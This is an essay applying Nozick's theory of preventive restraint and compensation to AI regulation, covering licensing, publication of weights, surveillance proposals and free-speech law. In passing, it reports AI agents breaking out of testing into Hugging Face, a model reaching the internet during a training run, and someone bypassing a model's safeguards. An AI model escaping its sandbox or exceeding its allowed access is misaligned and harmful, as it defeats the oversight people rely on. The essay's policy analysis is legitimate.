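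Even when the public may restrain someone, it must compensate them for the disadvantages the restraint causes. This is easy for weekly reporting, harder for a curfew and, Nozick thinks, almost impossible for preventive detention (pp. 143–144). Perhaps the public could compensate detainees by setting aside a pleasant area, fenced and guarded, with resort hotels and recreational facilities. It could charge them no more than their usual rent and food bills, and only if they could still earn about as much as before. If people started trying to get themselves sent there, the public would know the compensation was enough.

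Nozick describes such resorts to show supporters of preventive detention what they would have to pay for, not to recommend them. He doubts that even a resort would be enough compensation, since the other guests would all be dangerous people. Together, the cost of compensation and the further-decision test leave "little, if any, scope for legitimate preventive restraint".

He also asks why the public should not have to pay people whatever they demand to accept restraint. One reason is that only the dangerous man can sell his own restraint, so he could charge a monopolist's price for something that merely makes others safer. But this changes if the public only wants to bring the total danger below some limit. If forty of fifty AI developers had to stop, a government could pay the forty who asked for least, and a developer who demanded too much would lose the sale to another.

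### Training, releasing and publishing

Training a system that may act harmfully by itself is like starting the countdown. Even if everyone rightly trusts a developer completely, her good character does not reduce the danger of training an agent that might break out of its sandbox. The break-in at Hugging Face happened although no employee of OpenAI decided to commit it. Under the further-decision test, people may therefore restrain this kind of training if the danger is large enough and they compensate anyone they disadvantage.

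A developer could object that a model stored on a disk hurts nobody until someone makes the further decision to run it. But she may run it because she sincerely believes it is safe. That is not a decision to do wrong, so a firm resolve not to do wrong would not stop her. Developers also run their models during training, and one of OpenAI's models reached the internet in one such run in September 2026.

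Another objection is that the machine itself makes the further decision to do wrong. Nobody may forbid a couple to have children because a few children become murderers, and if AI systems became responsible agents, a developer might claim the same protection. The claim would be perverse, because a machine that understood the wrong it was doing would be no less dangerous than one that didn't. Parents also release one child at a time into a society that can usually restrain him, whereas a developer of superintelligence could not promise that society could restrain its system.

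A government might want to ban the same training for fear that a company would use a superintelligent system to seize power. That harm does require a further wrong decision, so the company is like the country that is growing stronger. Under Nozick's principle, the government may not ban the training for this reason unless the company plans a coup. Many people will find this hard to accept, since it might be impossible to stop the company afterwards. But the government can often justify a ban by the danger from the system itself, without guessing at anyone's future intentions.

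The same distinction applies to attacks on foreign developers. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, reports a suggestion that governments should consider airstrikes on data centres to stop the development of powerful systems. On Nozick's account, a country could not justify such a strike on the grounds that a rival was getting ahead in AI. It could claim self-defence only if the work might cause a disaster without anyone choosing to cause it, and it would first have to check the facts from the best feasible position.

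The test protects a developer who publishes a model's weights. A bakery that uses the model to write advertisements threatens nobody. A thief who uses it to imitate a daughter's voice decides for himself to do wrong, so people may stop him without stopping the publisher. The exception is a model that might break into computers even when a well-meaning baker runs it. Publishing that model could lead to harm without anyone else deciding to do wrong, and the danger is worse because the developer cannot switch off other people's copies.

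Publishing research is most like publishing the alarm plans, because a reader who learns a better training method must still build a system and decide to misuse it. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes how Ted Taylor, a designer of nuclear weapons, told a journalist that one way to make a crude bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. A physicist read the interview and worked out a design. Most readers still could not build the bomb, because plutonium is hard to make and governments control it. Similarly, a paper on training methods is less dangerous while training requires an enormous data centre. Publishing weights is riskier, because it gives people the finished system.

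Publishers can still sometimes be responsible for what readers do. Nozick rejects the idea that responsibility is like a bucket, so that whatever the criminal takes leaves less for everyone else (p. 130). Two people who murder a third together may each receive the full punishment. Someone who writes a manual to persuade people to commit murder may therefore be punishable along with those he persuades. A developer who publishes a model for bakers and students differs from this writer in not trying to bring about a wrong.

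### A release that makes mass killing easy

Suppose a developer publishes a model that can guide an amateur through making a disease that would kill 80 million people. Ten million people download it, and one in a million of them would use it this way. The expected number of attackers is ten, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. Each attacker must still decide to do wrong, so under the test nobody may forbid the release. The police would have to wait for the attackers to decide and then catch all of them in time.

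Nozick's reply that people must sometimes accept a weaker position seems plausible for two protective agencies but not here. One way out is that he designed the principle for people whose own later decisions might be wrong. He saw that it would also protect acts that only help others do wrong, but he didn't need to discuss any acts of that kind. Once the developer has published the weights, she has no later decision to make or reverse, so from the victims' position her act looks much like starting the device.

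However, this argument would justify banning kitchen knives unless the size of the harm counts as well. A company that sells millions of knives can be almost certain that some customer will stab somebody.

The narrow exception for catastrophe, which lets the doctor take a stranger's boat to deliver the vaccine, is a better answer. It covers the disease model but not knives or a model that helps people write convincing frauds. The government would need good evidence that the model gives amateurs the ability to cause a catastrophe and that stopping the release would prevent them from getting it. If the same instructions were already on a public website, a ban would achieve nothing. The developer should also remain free to publish a version without the dangerous ability, if she can make one that users cannot easily restore.

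### Restricting persons and restricting acts

Preventive detention seems wrong partly because it singles out a person for what officials think he is like. Once the state has classed him as dangerous, he can't escape the restriction by doing something else. Most proposed rules for AI are different. A limit on the size of training runs, for example, applies to anyone who wants to exceed it, and a developer can avoid it by training a smaller model.

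The wording of a rule doesn't settle whether it targets an act or a person. A law that covers only companies spending over $1 billion on a training run may apply to just five well-known firms. Gun control restricts an act, but Nozick still counts it as preventive restraint because its purpose is to stop owners from making a wrong decision later. So the reason for a rule matters more than its form. A rule against training systems that might escape restricts a dangerous act, but a rule that barred a researcher from the field because of her nationality or opinions would restrict a person, even if it didn't name her.

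Rules based on a company's record fall somewhere between these. After the break-ins of 2026, a government might require OpenAI, but not a more careful rival, to admit inspectors. This would single out OpenAI, but because of its past conduct.

Nozick thinks preventive restraint might be legitimate for people who cannot make decisions at all and are "merely mechanisms now set into operation" (p. 143). This is an unpleasant way to regard a human being but a fair description of many AI agents. Sandboxing an agent is the least troubling kind of preventive restraint, at least if the agent has no rights.

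### Huemer's argument for an intrusive state

In *The Case for Tyranny*, Michael Huemer (2020), a philosopher sympathetic to libertarianism, presents an argument against it that he finds hard to answer. Freer societies have more crime, he thinks, but until now this has been a small drawback because one criminal could not do much damage. Technology is becoming more powerful and cheaper to use, however, and almost anything that can do great good can also do great harm. If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything. Huemer thinks the species would then last about a day, because even though people aren't especially wicked, someone among eight billion would think it a good idea.

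Huemer considers several remedies. A government could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, but it might not recognise them in time. People could build defences, but destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. He recalls the American defence secretary Robert McNamara telling the Soviets that if they built a missile defence, the United States would simply build more missiles. The remaining option is to watch everyone all the time, including government officials. Huemer ends by asking readers for a better solution.

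One reader suggested making the sellers of dangerous technology liable for what customers did with it, so that the sellers would investigate buyers thoroughly. That might work for a company that sells access to a model, but not for one that gives the weights to strangers. Other readers hoped that people could become morally better through culture or genetic engineering. Huemer replied that culture and evolution already make murder and suicide rare, but not rare enough if eight billion people can each end the world.

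His estimate of the stakes depends on counting future people. If humanity lasted a million years at its present size, about 100 trillion people would live, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 100 million lives. A loss that large could justify almost any restriction. Schmidt, in *The Freedom of Future People*, accepts that concern for the freedom of future people can justify some limits on ours, as with climate change. But he argues that it probably does not justify extreme limits, because whatever protects freedom now tends to protect it in the future too.

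### The vulnerable world

Bostrom developed a similar argument in 2019. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In one of his examples, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will reach a level at which the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, the world cannot reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay by Maxwell Tabarrok, quotes Bostrom's definition of devastation, which includes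 any event that kills at least 15% of the world's people.

Bostrom calls one possible remedy the High-tech Panopticon. Everybody would wear a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software would scan the images for suspicious behaviour and alert an officer, who could question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates this might cost $140 a person each year, or about $1.1 trillion for everyone alive. According to The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, he thinks that in some cases the system would have to exist before the dangerous technology.

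Bostrom presents this only as a reason for more surveillance, one that other reasons might outweigh. After describing it too loosely as Bostrom's plan, Tabarrok conceded the point to a commenter on the forum version of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*.

The tag is a preventive restraint in Nozick's sense, like having to report to an official every week, except that the reporting never stops. His requirement that restrained people be compensated gives surprisingly little protection against it. In a footnote, he says that a village too poor to compensate the people it restrains may still restrain them if everyone else gives up enough to be equally badly off (p. 146). If everyone wears a tag, everyone is already equally badly off, so that condition is met.

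Compensation might not prevent large-scale detention either. Bostrom expects that if terrorists had destroyed several cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Keeping each in a resort at $100,000 a year would cost $80 billion, or $10 for each person alive, and frightened people would pay far more. The further-decision test would protect innocent people much better, since the state would be restraining them for decisions they had not made. But a grave enough catastrophe could override the test.

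### The dangers of the remedy

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the threat from small groups is growing as people suppose. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see data showing that such groups can do more damage than they used to, and he quotes others who found no strong trend. His evidence is older than today's AI agents, and a technology that suddenly made killing easy would not show up as a trend beforehand. His stronger objection is that a government planning around an extreme but unlikely disaster may neglect the extreme but unlikely disasters that strong governments cause.

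In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more (quoted in Econlib, 2008). He admits that the figure is a guess. An Econlib post from 2005 explains his reasoning. Totalitarian states survive only if each leader finds a successor who shares his beliefs. While free countries exist, future leaders see how much better people live there and lose their faith. A state that cuts its future leaders off from the outside falls behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so Caplan regards movement towards one as the great political danger.

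Surveillance might also produce some of the people it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarianism turns a significant number of people against humanity. His example comes from a Chinese novel in which an astrophysicist invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is poor evidence for this, but the suggestion is plausible, and even a few such people would matter if one were enough to end the world.

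Huemer granted his readers' point that states themselves threaten human survival, but replied that this does not settle what to do about dangerous individuals. He is right, and a libertarian who only lists the state's crimes has not answered him. Tabarrok answers that most dangerous technologies have several antidotes, and commenters on his essay suggested that vaccines or protective equipment could replace surveillance. This seems right for diseases, but it is hard to imagine a similar defense against a superintelligent machine.

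Ćirković would map technologies before anyone develops them, so that governments could leave the black balls in the urn. He compares this to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to someone who doesn't know what the parts do but is routine for a mechanic. Unlike car repair, though, nobody has done this before, and a map of the most dangerous technologies would help people who want to use them to cause harm.

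His proposal still suggests why a libertarian might accept some early restrictions. If only a few laboratories can build a system capable of teaching anyone to kill millions, a government can inspect them without watching anybody else. If it waits until the system is on every laptop, the only remaining protection may be to watch everyone who owns one. Thierer would call even early inspection futile if it required a worldwide ban, because he thinks countries will not give up abilities that their enemies are developing, and he may be right about that. The case for inspecting a few laboratories also weakens as computers get cheaper, because more people will be able to build such systems at home.

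## Libertarian arguments against AI licensing and prior restraint

A government that inspects a few laboratories might go further and require them to get permission before training or releasing a system. Most libertarian writers on AI oppose this. They rarely cite Nozick, whose theory supports their arguments about rights much better than those that concern only the expected results of regulation.

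### Licences and weaker rules

A licensing law forbids doing something without first getting official permission. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) discusses a demanding version called approval regulation, in which the government requires certain tests and bases its permission partly or wholly on the results. The American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new medicines this way. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* quotes a proposal by Markus Anderljung and colleagues to require a licence for deploying a frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems), and perhaps for developing one.

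Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, distinguish licensing from disclosure, registration and auditing. A disclosure duty makes a developer publish or report certain facts, an audit lets an outsider check her work, and liability makes her pay for damage afterwards. Under all of these she may proceed without approval. But an audit becomes a licence if she may not release her system until the auditor is satisfied, and compulsory insurance can have the same effect if no insurer will cover her.

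In Nozick's terms, a licensing law is a prohibition with exceptions, since it punishes people who act without permission even if they harm nobody. A disclosure law also punishes people who have harmed nobody, but it burdens them much less. A developer who has to write a report is hardly disadvantaged, so the public would owe her little or nothing under Nozick's principle of compensation.

### The law at the end of 2026

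Most current AI laws fall into the weaker categories. For example, three state laws require disclosure but don't make developers ask permission. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois requires employers that use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal to tell workers.

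The European Union's AI Act comes closer to licensing. It requires developers of the most powerful general models to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. It will also require "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to pass an assessment before sale, although the company will usually do the assessment itself.

American federal policy has been less consistent. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it invites companies to submit unreleased frontier models for government tests up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Just Security quotes a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But within days, the Commerce Department demanded a licence for two of Anthropic's models.

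Congress is considering several AI bills. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would require audits and incident reports, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a safety agency.

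Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors is rewriting it so that states can keep stricter laws. But National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that Democrats disagree about licensing, with some preferring a federal charter like a bank's, and that Trump can veto whatever they pass.

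### Who has to prove what

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, has long championed what he calls permissionless innovation. In R Street's *Weekend Interview*, he describes it as simply freedom applied to technology and contrasts it with the "mother, may I" approach of making inventors ask first. R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* adds his main qualification, that people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with particular abuses.

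This libertarian argument against AI licensing is based on rights. Nozick accepts its starting point, since he puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop a programmer from using her own computers. A law that requires every programmer to prove her innocence reverses that burden.

Nozick's principle about knowledge, though, shifts the burden of proof to the actor for some acts. A firm that wants to demolish a block of flats must check that the flats are empty, because it knows that the explosion will kill anyone inside. The neighbours don't have to prove that someone is there. Thierer's presumption holds for most AI work, which is more like opening a shop, but not for a developer who believes that her own system is deadly by default.

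Thierer's qualification is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely show that a threat is concrete without seeing the developer's test results. A libertarian who wants the government to prove its case should therefore object less to disclosure laws than to licensing, because without disclosure the government may have no way to do so.

### What officials know

The most common complaint about licensing is that officials will make bad decisions. Officials will probably be blamed for approving a harmful product, but few people notice the patients who die waiting for a delayed one. Marchand, in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, fears that officials would refuse AI services that could save countless patients on the hunch that the services might one day give bad advice.

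Critics of AI licensing usually cite the FDA's record. The Out of Control newsletter post *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that the agency approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could buy it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. It cites estimates that delays to this drug and others like it caused thousands of deaths a year. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) notes that federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, whereas developers often build a new model in months.

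Libertarians can also object to the FDA on the basis of rights rather than consequences. Nozick holds that the state may not restrict people's choices for their own good. On this view, if a patient wants to buy a drug that endangers only herself, and a company wants to sell it, the FDA violates both their rights by stopping the sale. A regulator would do the same by banning an AI doctor that endangers only the adults who choose to consult it. Patients have no such right to use a system that also endangers their neighbours, and nuclear plant licensing is a better comparison for such systems than drug licensing.

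The complaint about ignorance also applies to developers. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) says no one knows what made the models the government held back too dangerous, or what would make them safe enough. If so, the companies that built them don't know either.

A delay may still be justified. Suppose a review causes a three-month delay to a system that would save 100,000 lives a year. The delay would lead to 25,000 deaths, but in a world of eight billion people, it would save more lives than that in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 320,000. However, a review by people who cannot tell a dangerous system from a safe one may not lower the chance at all, and AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that official approval can create a false sense of security.

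Carpenter and Ezell take the idea of approval seriously but list several reasons why it suits AI poorly. Regulators would struggle to define the product, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, and many companies may contribute to one system. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests, and experience with other kinds of regulation, could overcome some of these problems. The problems are a good reason to develop the tests before the licences, but a much weaker reason never to have licences.

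Release licences would also miss some of the worst dangers. Encode quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University as saying that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use their models internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on unreleased OpenAI models, which would not yet have needed a release licence. A training licence would cover such cases, but officials would have to judge a system that did not exist yet.

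### Licences that protect large companies

Critics also expect large companies to use licensing to their advantage. AEI says established developers can absorb compliance costs more easily than start-ups can, and that economists were not very surprised when Sam Altman asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue has to close. R Street Institute quotes an open-source programmer who says that people working from "dorm rooms and dining tables" could not meet such requirements.

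A compute threshold would answer most of the worry that licensing shuts out small developers. Training a model with 10^26 operations costs many millions of dollars, more than a student could afford. The threshold would cover more people as computing became cheaper, unless legislators raised it. But small developers have no special right to endanger strangers, and a rule that only rich companies can satisfy may still be right if the danger is great enough.

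The argument that licensing invites capture also concerns consequences, although Nozick gives a version of it that concerns rights. He argues that rich people seek political power because a state with more than minimal functions can use that power to enrich some at the expense of others (p. 272). If the state lost its illegitimate power to grant favours, he says, people would have much less reason to try to capture it. A licensing office has this kind of power if it can deny a firm's rivals permission to trade, but much less of it if it can refuse only work above a published level of danger.

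Suspicion of companies' motives can also go too far. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, in the newsletter Out of Control, recalls the charge by David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, that Anthropic exaggerates dangers to obtain regulations that hurt its competitors. It then suggests that Anthropic might benefit even from the June order that took its best models off the market, because the order set a precedent for licensing. If such an order counts as evidence that a company has captured its regulator, it is hard to see what would count as evidence against capture. Even if Anthropic profits from fear of AI, its warnings may still be correct.

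### Leaving harm to the courts

Targeted laws against abuses, which Thierer prefers, work mostly after the fact. A fraudster who uses AI goes to prison for fraud, and a company whose system injures someone pays damages. For ordinary harm, this is close to Nozick's second way of treating risky acts, which allows them as long as people compensate anyone they harm. Courts also need less foresight than a licensing office because they judge accidents that have already happened.

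But courts cannot act after a disaster that leaves no judges, plaintiffs or defendants. They also act too late if a developer publishes a model that helps amateurs make pathogens, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Anderljung and colleagues defend licensing as a way to prevent harm, and point out that governments already require licences in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

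A libertarian may reply that every death is irreversible, yet we let people drive and leave much of the resulting harm to the courts. That is true, but the law of road accidents works because there are many small accidents. Judges, insurers and carmakers can learn from each one, and nearly everyone survives to apply the lessons. Nobody could learn from an AI system's first serious failure if it killed everyone.

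A better libertarian reply is that courts can act before harm occurs by issuing an injunction, an order to stop. A person who feared a particular laboratory would have to bring evidence, the developer could answer it, and other developers could continue their work. This keeps the burden of proof on the person seeking the restriction, as Thierer wants. It also fits Nozick's view that endangered individuals may defend themselves and that groups have no rights beyond those of their members.

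Injunctions would probably be enough for dangers that build up slowly and in public, but they are less suitable for AI because the developer holds most of the evidence and an accident may take only days. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within days of the company restarting its tests, which is quicker than most lawsuits. Compulsory disclosure and audits would make injunctions more useful by providing evidence earlier. For a system that might give no warning, only a rule that applies beforehand can help. Nozick's theory allows such a rule if the risk is large and the people who impose the rule compensate anyone it disadvantages.

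### The Fable order and the danger of state control

Libertarians had long warned that politicians would misuse the power to approve AI, and in June 2026 they got an example. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the company's newest models. The requirement applied even within the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no practical way to separate foreigners from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

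R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticizes the government for publishing no criteria, giving no notice, and acting on another party's report that it could bypass the models' safeguards. The same method worked on a rival's model, which the government left alone. The institute concludes that the order gave this government and its successors a tool to use against any company that became inconvenient.

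There was also reason to suspect that a grudge motivated the June restrictions. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, a federal judge, Rita Lin, later ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation. The government lifted the restrictions after a few weeks, once it had agreed on guardrails with the company.

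The James Madison Institute argues that approval could become a means of control. If a company can't earn anything from a model until officials approve it, those officials can demand concessions unrelated to safety. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump's AI plan clears the field* goes further and claims that the real AI problem is government. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports that Thierer thinks catching unlicensed developers would require "Orwellian" surveillance and doubts that China would follow the same rules.

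Nozick's theory gives its strongest support to the argument from state control. No individual has a right to demand favours in return for letting a harmless person work, so on his view officials have no such right either. An official who approves a safe model only if the army may use it resembles a gangster who charges a shopkeeper for not burning down his shop, because the developer and the shopkeeper each get nothing in return except being left alone.

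But the Fable affair is a poor argument for having no AI law. No law had created a licensing system for AI, and Trump had disclaimed one in his own order, yet officials found an export statute they could use. Londoño considers an FDA-style regime deeply flawed, but he admits that one set up by Congress would have to give public reasons and allow appeals. The progressive Center for American Progress agrees that the present "voluntary" system amounts to de facto licensing. A narrow statute with published standards might therefore limit officials more than having no AI law does.

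Leaving companies alone also has dangers. A developer with a powerful enough system could come to rule people without being a government, and Nozick's further-decision test would protect her from restraint until she planned to do so. Someone who fears tyranny from the state but not from a company with the same power needs to explain the difference. Customers' ability to leave does not explain it once the company no longer needs customers.

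### Prior restraint

In American law, an objection to licensing may succeed even if the licence would prevent harm. The First Amendment forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means requiring official permission before publication or forbidding publication in advance. A writer who libels someone may have to pay damages after readers have seen what she wrote, whereas a censor can suppress a book without the public ever finding out what was in it.

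In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges close scandalous newspapers, but said a government might stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), it refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it held that where a state requires permission to show a film, the censor must act quickly, and must promptly go to a judge and prove his case if he wants to forbid the film.

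The closest precedent for prior restraint to prevent a catastrophe is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He accepted that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, but he thought a mistaken ruling in its favour might lead to thermonuclear annihilation. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Both sides can cite the case, since the judge accepted the argument from irreversible disaster but the restraint did not keep the information from being published.

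A precedent for software is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it. Federal rules required a licence to export encryption software, and treated posting it online as export. Two of three appeals judges held that source code, the form in which programmers write and read programs, is expression. They found the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants lacked the safeguards that *Freedman* required.

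*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The judges stressed that they were not ruling that all software is expressive. The full appeals court then withdrew the ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling is not binding. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did.

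### Whether model weights are speech

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from the code in Bernstein's case because people use source code to explain ideas to one another, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes or can read the weights. Leading experts needed months to begin to understand what was happening inside one medium-sized model.

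The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, focuses on what models produce, arguing that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's limits. Peter Salib, a law professor, thinks AI outputs get only the weaker protection that the law gives to tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers.

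These positions conflict less than they seem to, because weights can be unprotected even if users have a right to read what a model writes. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) takes roughly this view, finding some protection for algorithms and perhaps outputs but probably none for weights. Mark and Scher both work for organisations concerned about AI catastrophe, so they have reason to favour this conclusion, but it seems right. Refusing to license models because of their politics would be censorship, but refusing to license models that can break into power stations would regulate what the machine does, like the rule in *Corley*.

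The courts have not settled the matter. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over a chatbot that her son had used before he killed himself, and a Florida judge declined at an early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Judge Lin's ruling rested on the First Amendment, but it protected Anthropic from punishment for criticising the government and did not protect its models. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion, a company whose Canadian staff lost access to their tools, has challenged the June order.

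Libertarians disagree about how far to rely on free-speech arguments. Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who wants test cases on whether creating and using frontier AI is protected expression, but thinks his allies need a better argument than "code is speech". Nozick's theory does not depend on that argument, because it protects everything a person does that doesn't violate somebody's rights and gives speech no special status. On his view, a harmless program has the same protection from censorship as a poem, and a dangerous program gets no extra protection because it is written in words.

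### The right to compute

Some libertarians want legislatures to protect computing. Montana passed the first law of this kind in April 2025. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires any state action that restricts people's private ownership or use of computers for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The legislature based the right on the state constitution's protection of property and free expression.

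MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* explains that this standard, called strict scrutiny, is the most demanding one American courts use. It puts Thierer's burden of proof into law, so a Montana agency that wanted to limit training runs would have to show that the limit was necessary and that no milder rule would work.

Montana's law is less of an obstacle to safety rules than it seems. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) describes a compelling interest as one of the highest order in protecting the public, and preventing mass death surely qualifies. A limit on only very dangerous training might therefore survive, though not one that covered students' coursework. The law also binds only Montana, so it could not stop Congress from licensing developers there.

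Nozick would like Montana's emphasis on property, since a person who owns a computer may use it as she pleases if she respects other people's rights. But he would object that a compelling public interest is not enough to override her right. He would ask whether the forbidden use endangers anyone, and who will compensate the owner if the ban disadvantages her. Montana's test lets the state restrict her for a compelling interest without compensating her.

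### Libertarians who accept some restrictions

Several critics of licensing still support some legislation. Londoño asks Congress for rules that apply only to significant risks, with clear standards and checks on the regulators. *Out of Control* likewise calls for a balanced statute on frontier model safety, applied by civilian officials. Both apparently favor known rules over dependence on a president's goodwill.

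Ball, who helped to write Trump's AI Action Plan, argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the June order had become an involuntary licensing system in practice. According to SmarterX, he would stop regulating individual models and have government-certified independent auditors check each laboratory against its own published safety framework. This would cover internal use, which release licences miss, and officials would not have to decide which models the public may see. But a laboratory with a careless framework could pass easily unless someone also set minimum standards.

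A few libertarians are more open to restriction because of the stakes. Huemer, for example, fears that cheap, destructive technology may leave no alternative to intrusive government. Nozick would let people forbid some dangerous acts, but only if they compensated those disadvantaged by the prohibition.

Neither Londoño nor Out of Control discusses compensation, although it would address a fear they share. If the Commerce Department had owed money to everyone its June order disadvantaged, it would have had a financial reason to examine the evidence first. Anthropic, with billions in revenue, could have claimed nothing under Nozick's principle. Legion told the court that the harm to it was "existential", and its owners and staff might have had a claim if they had lost their livelihoods.
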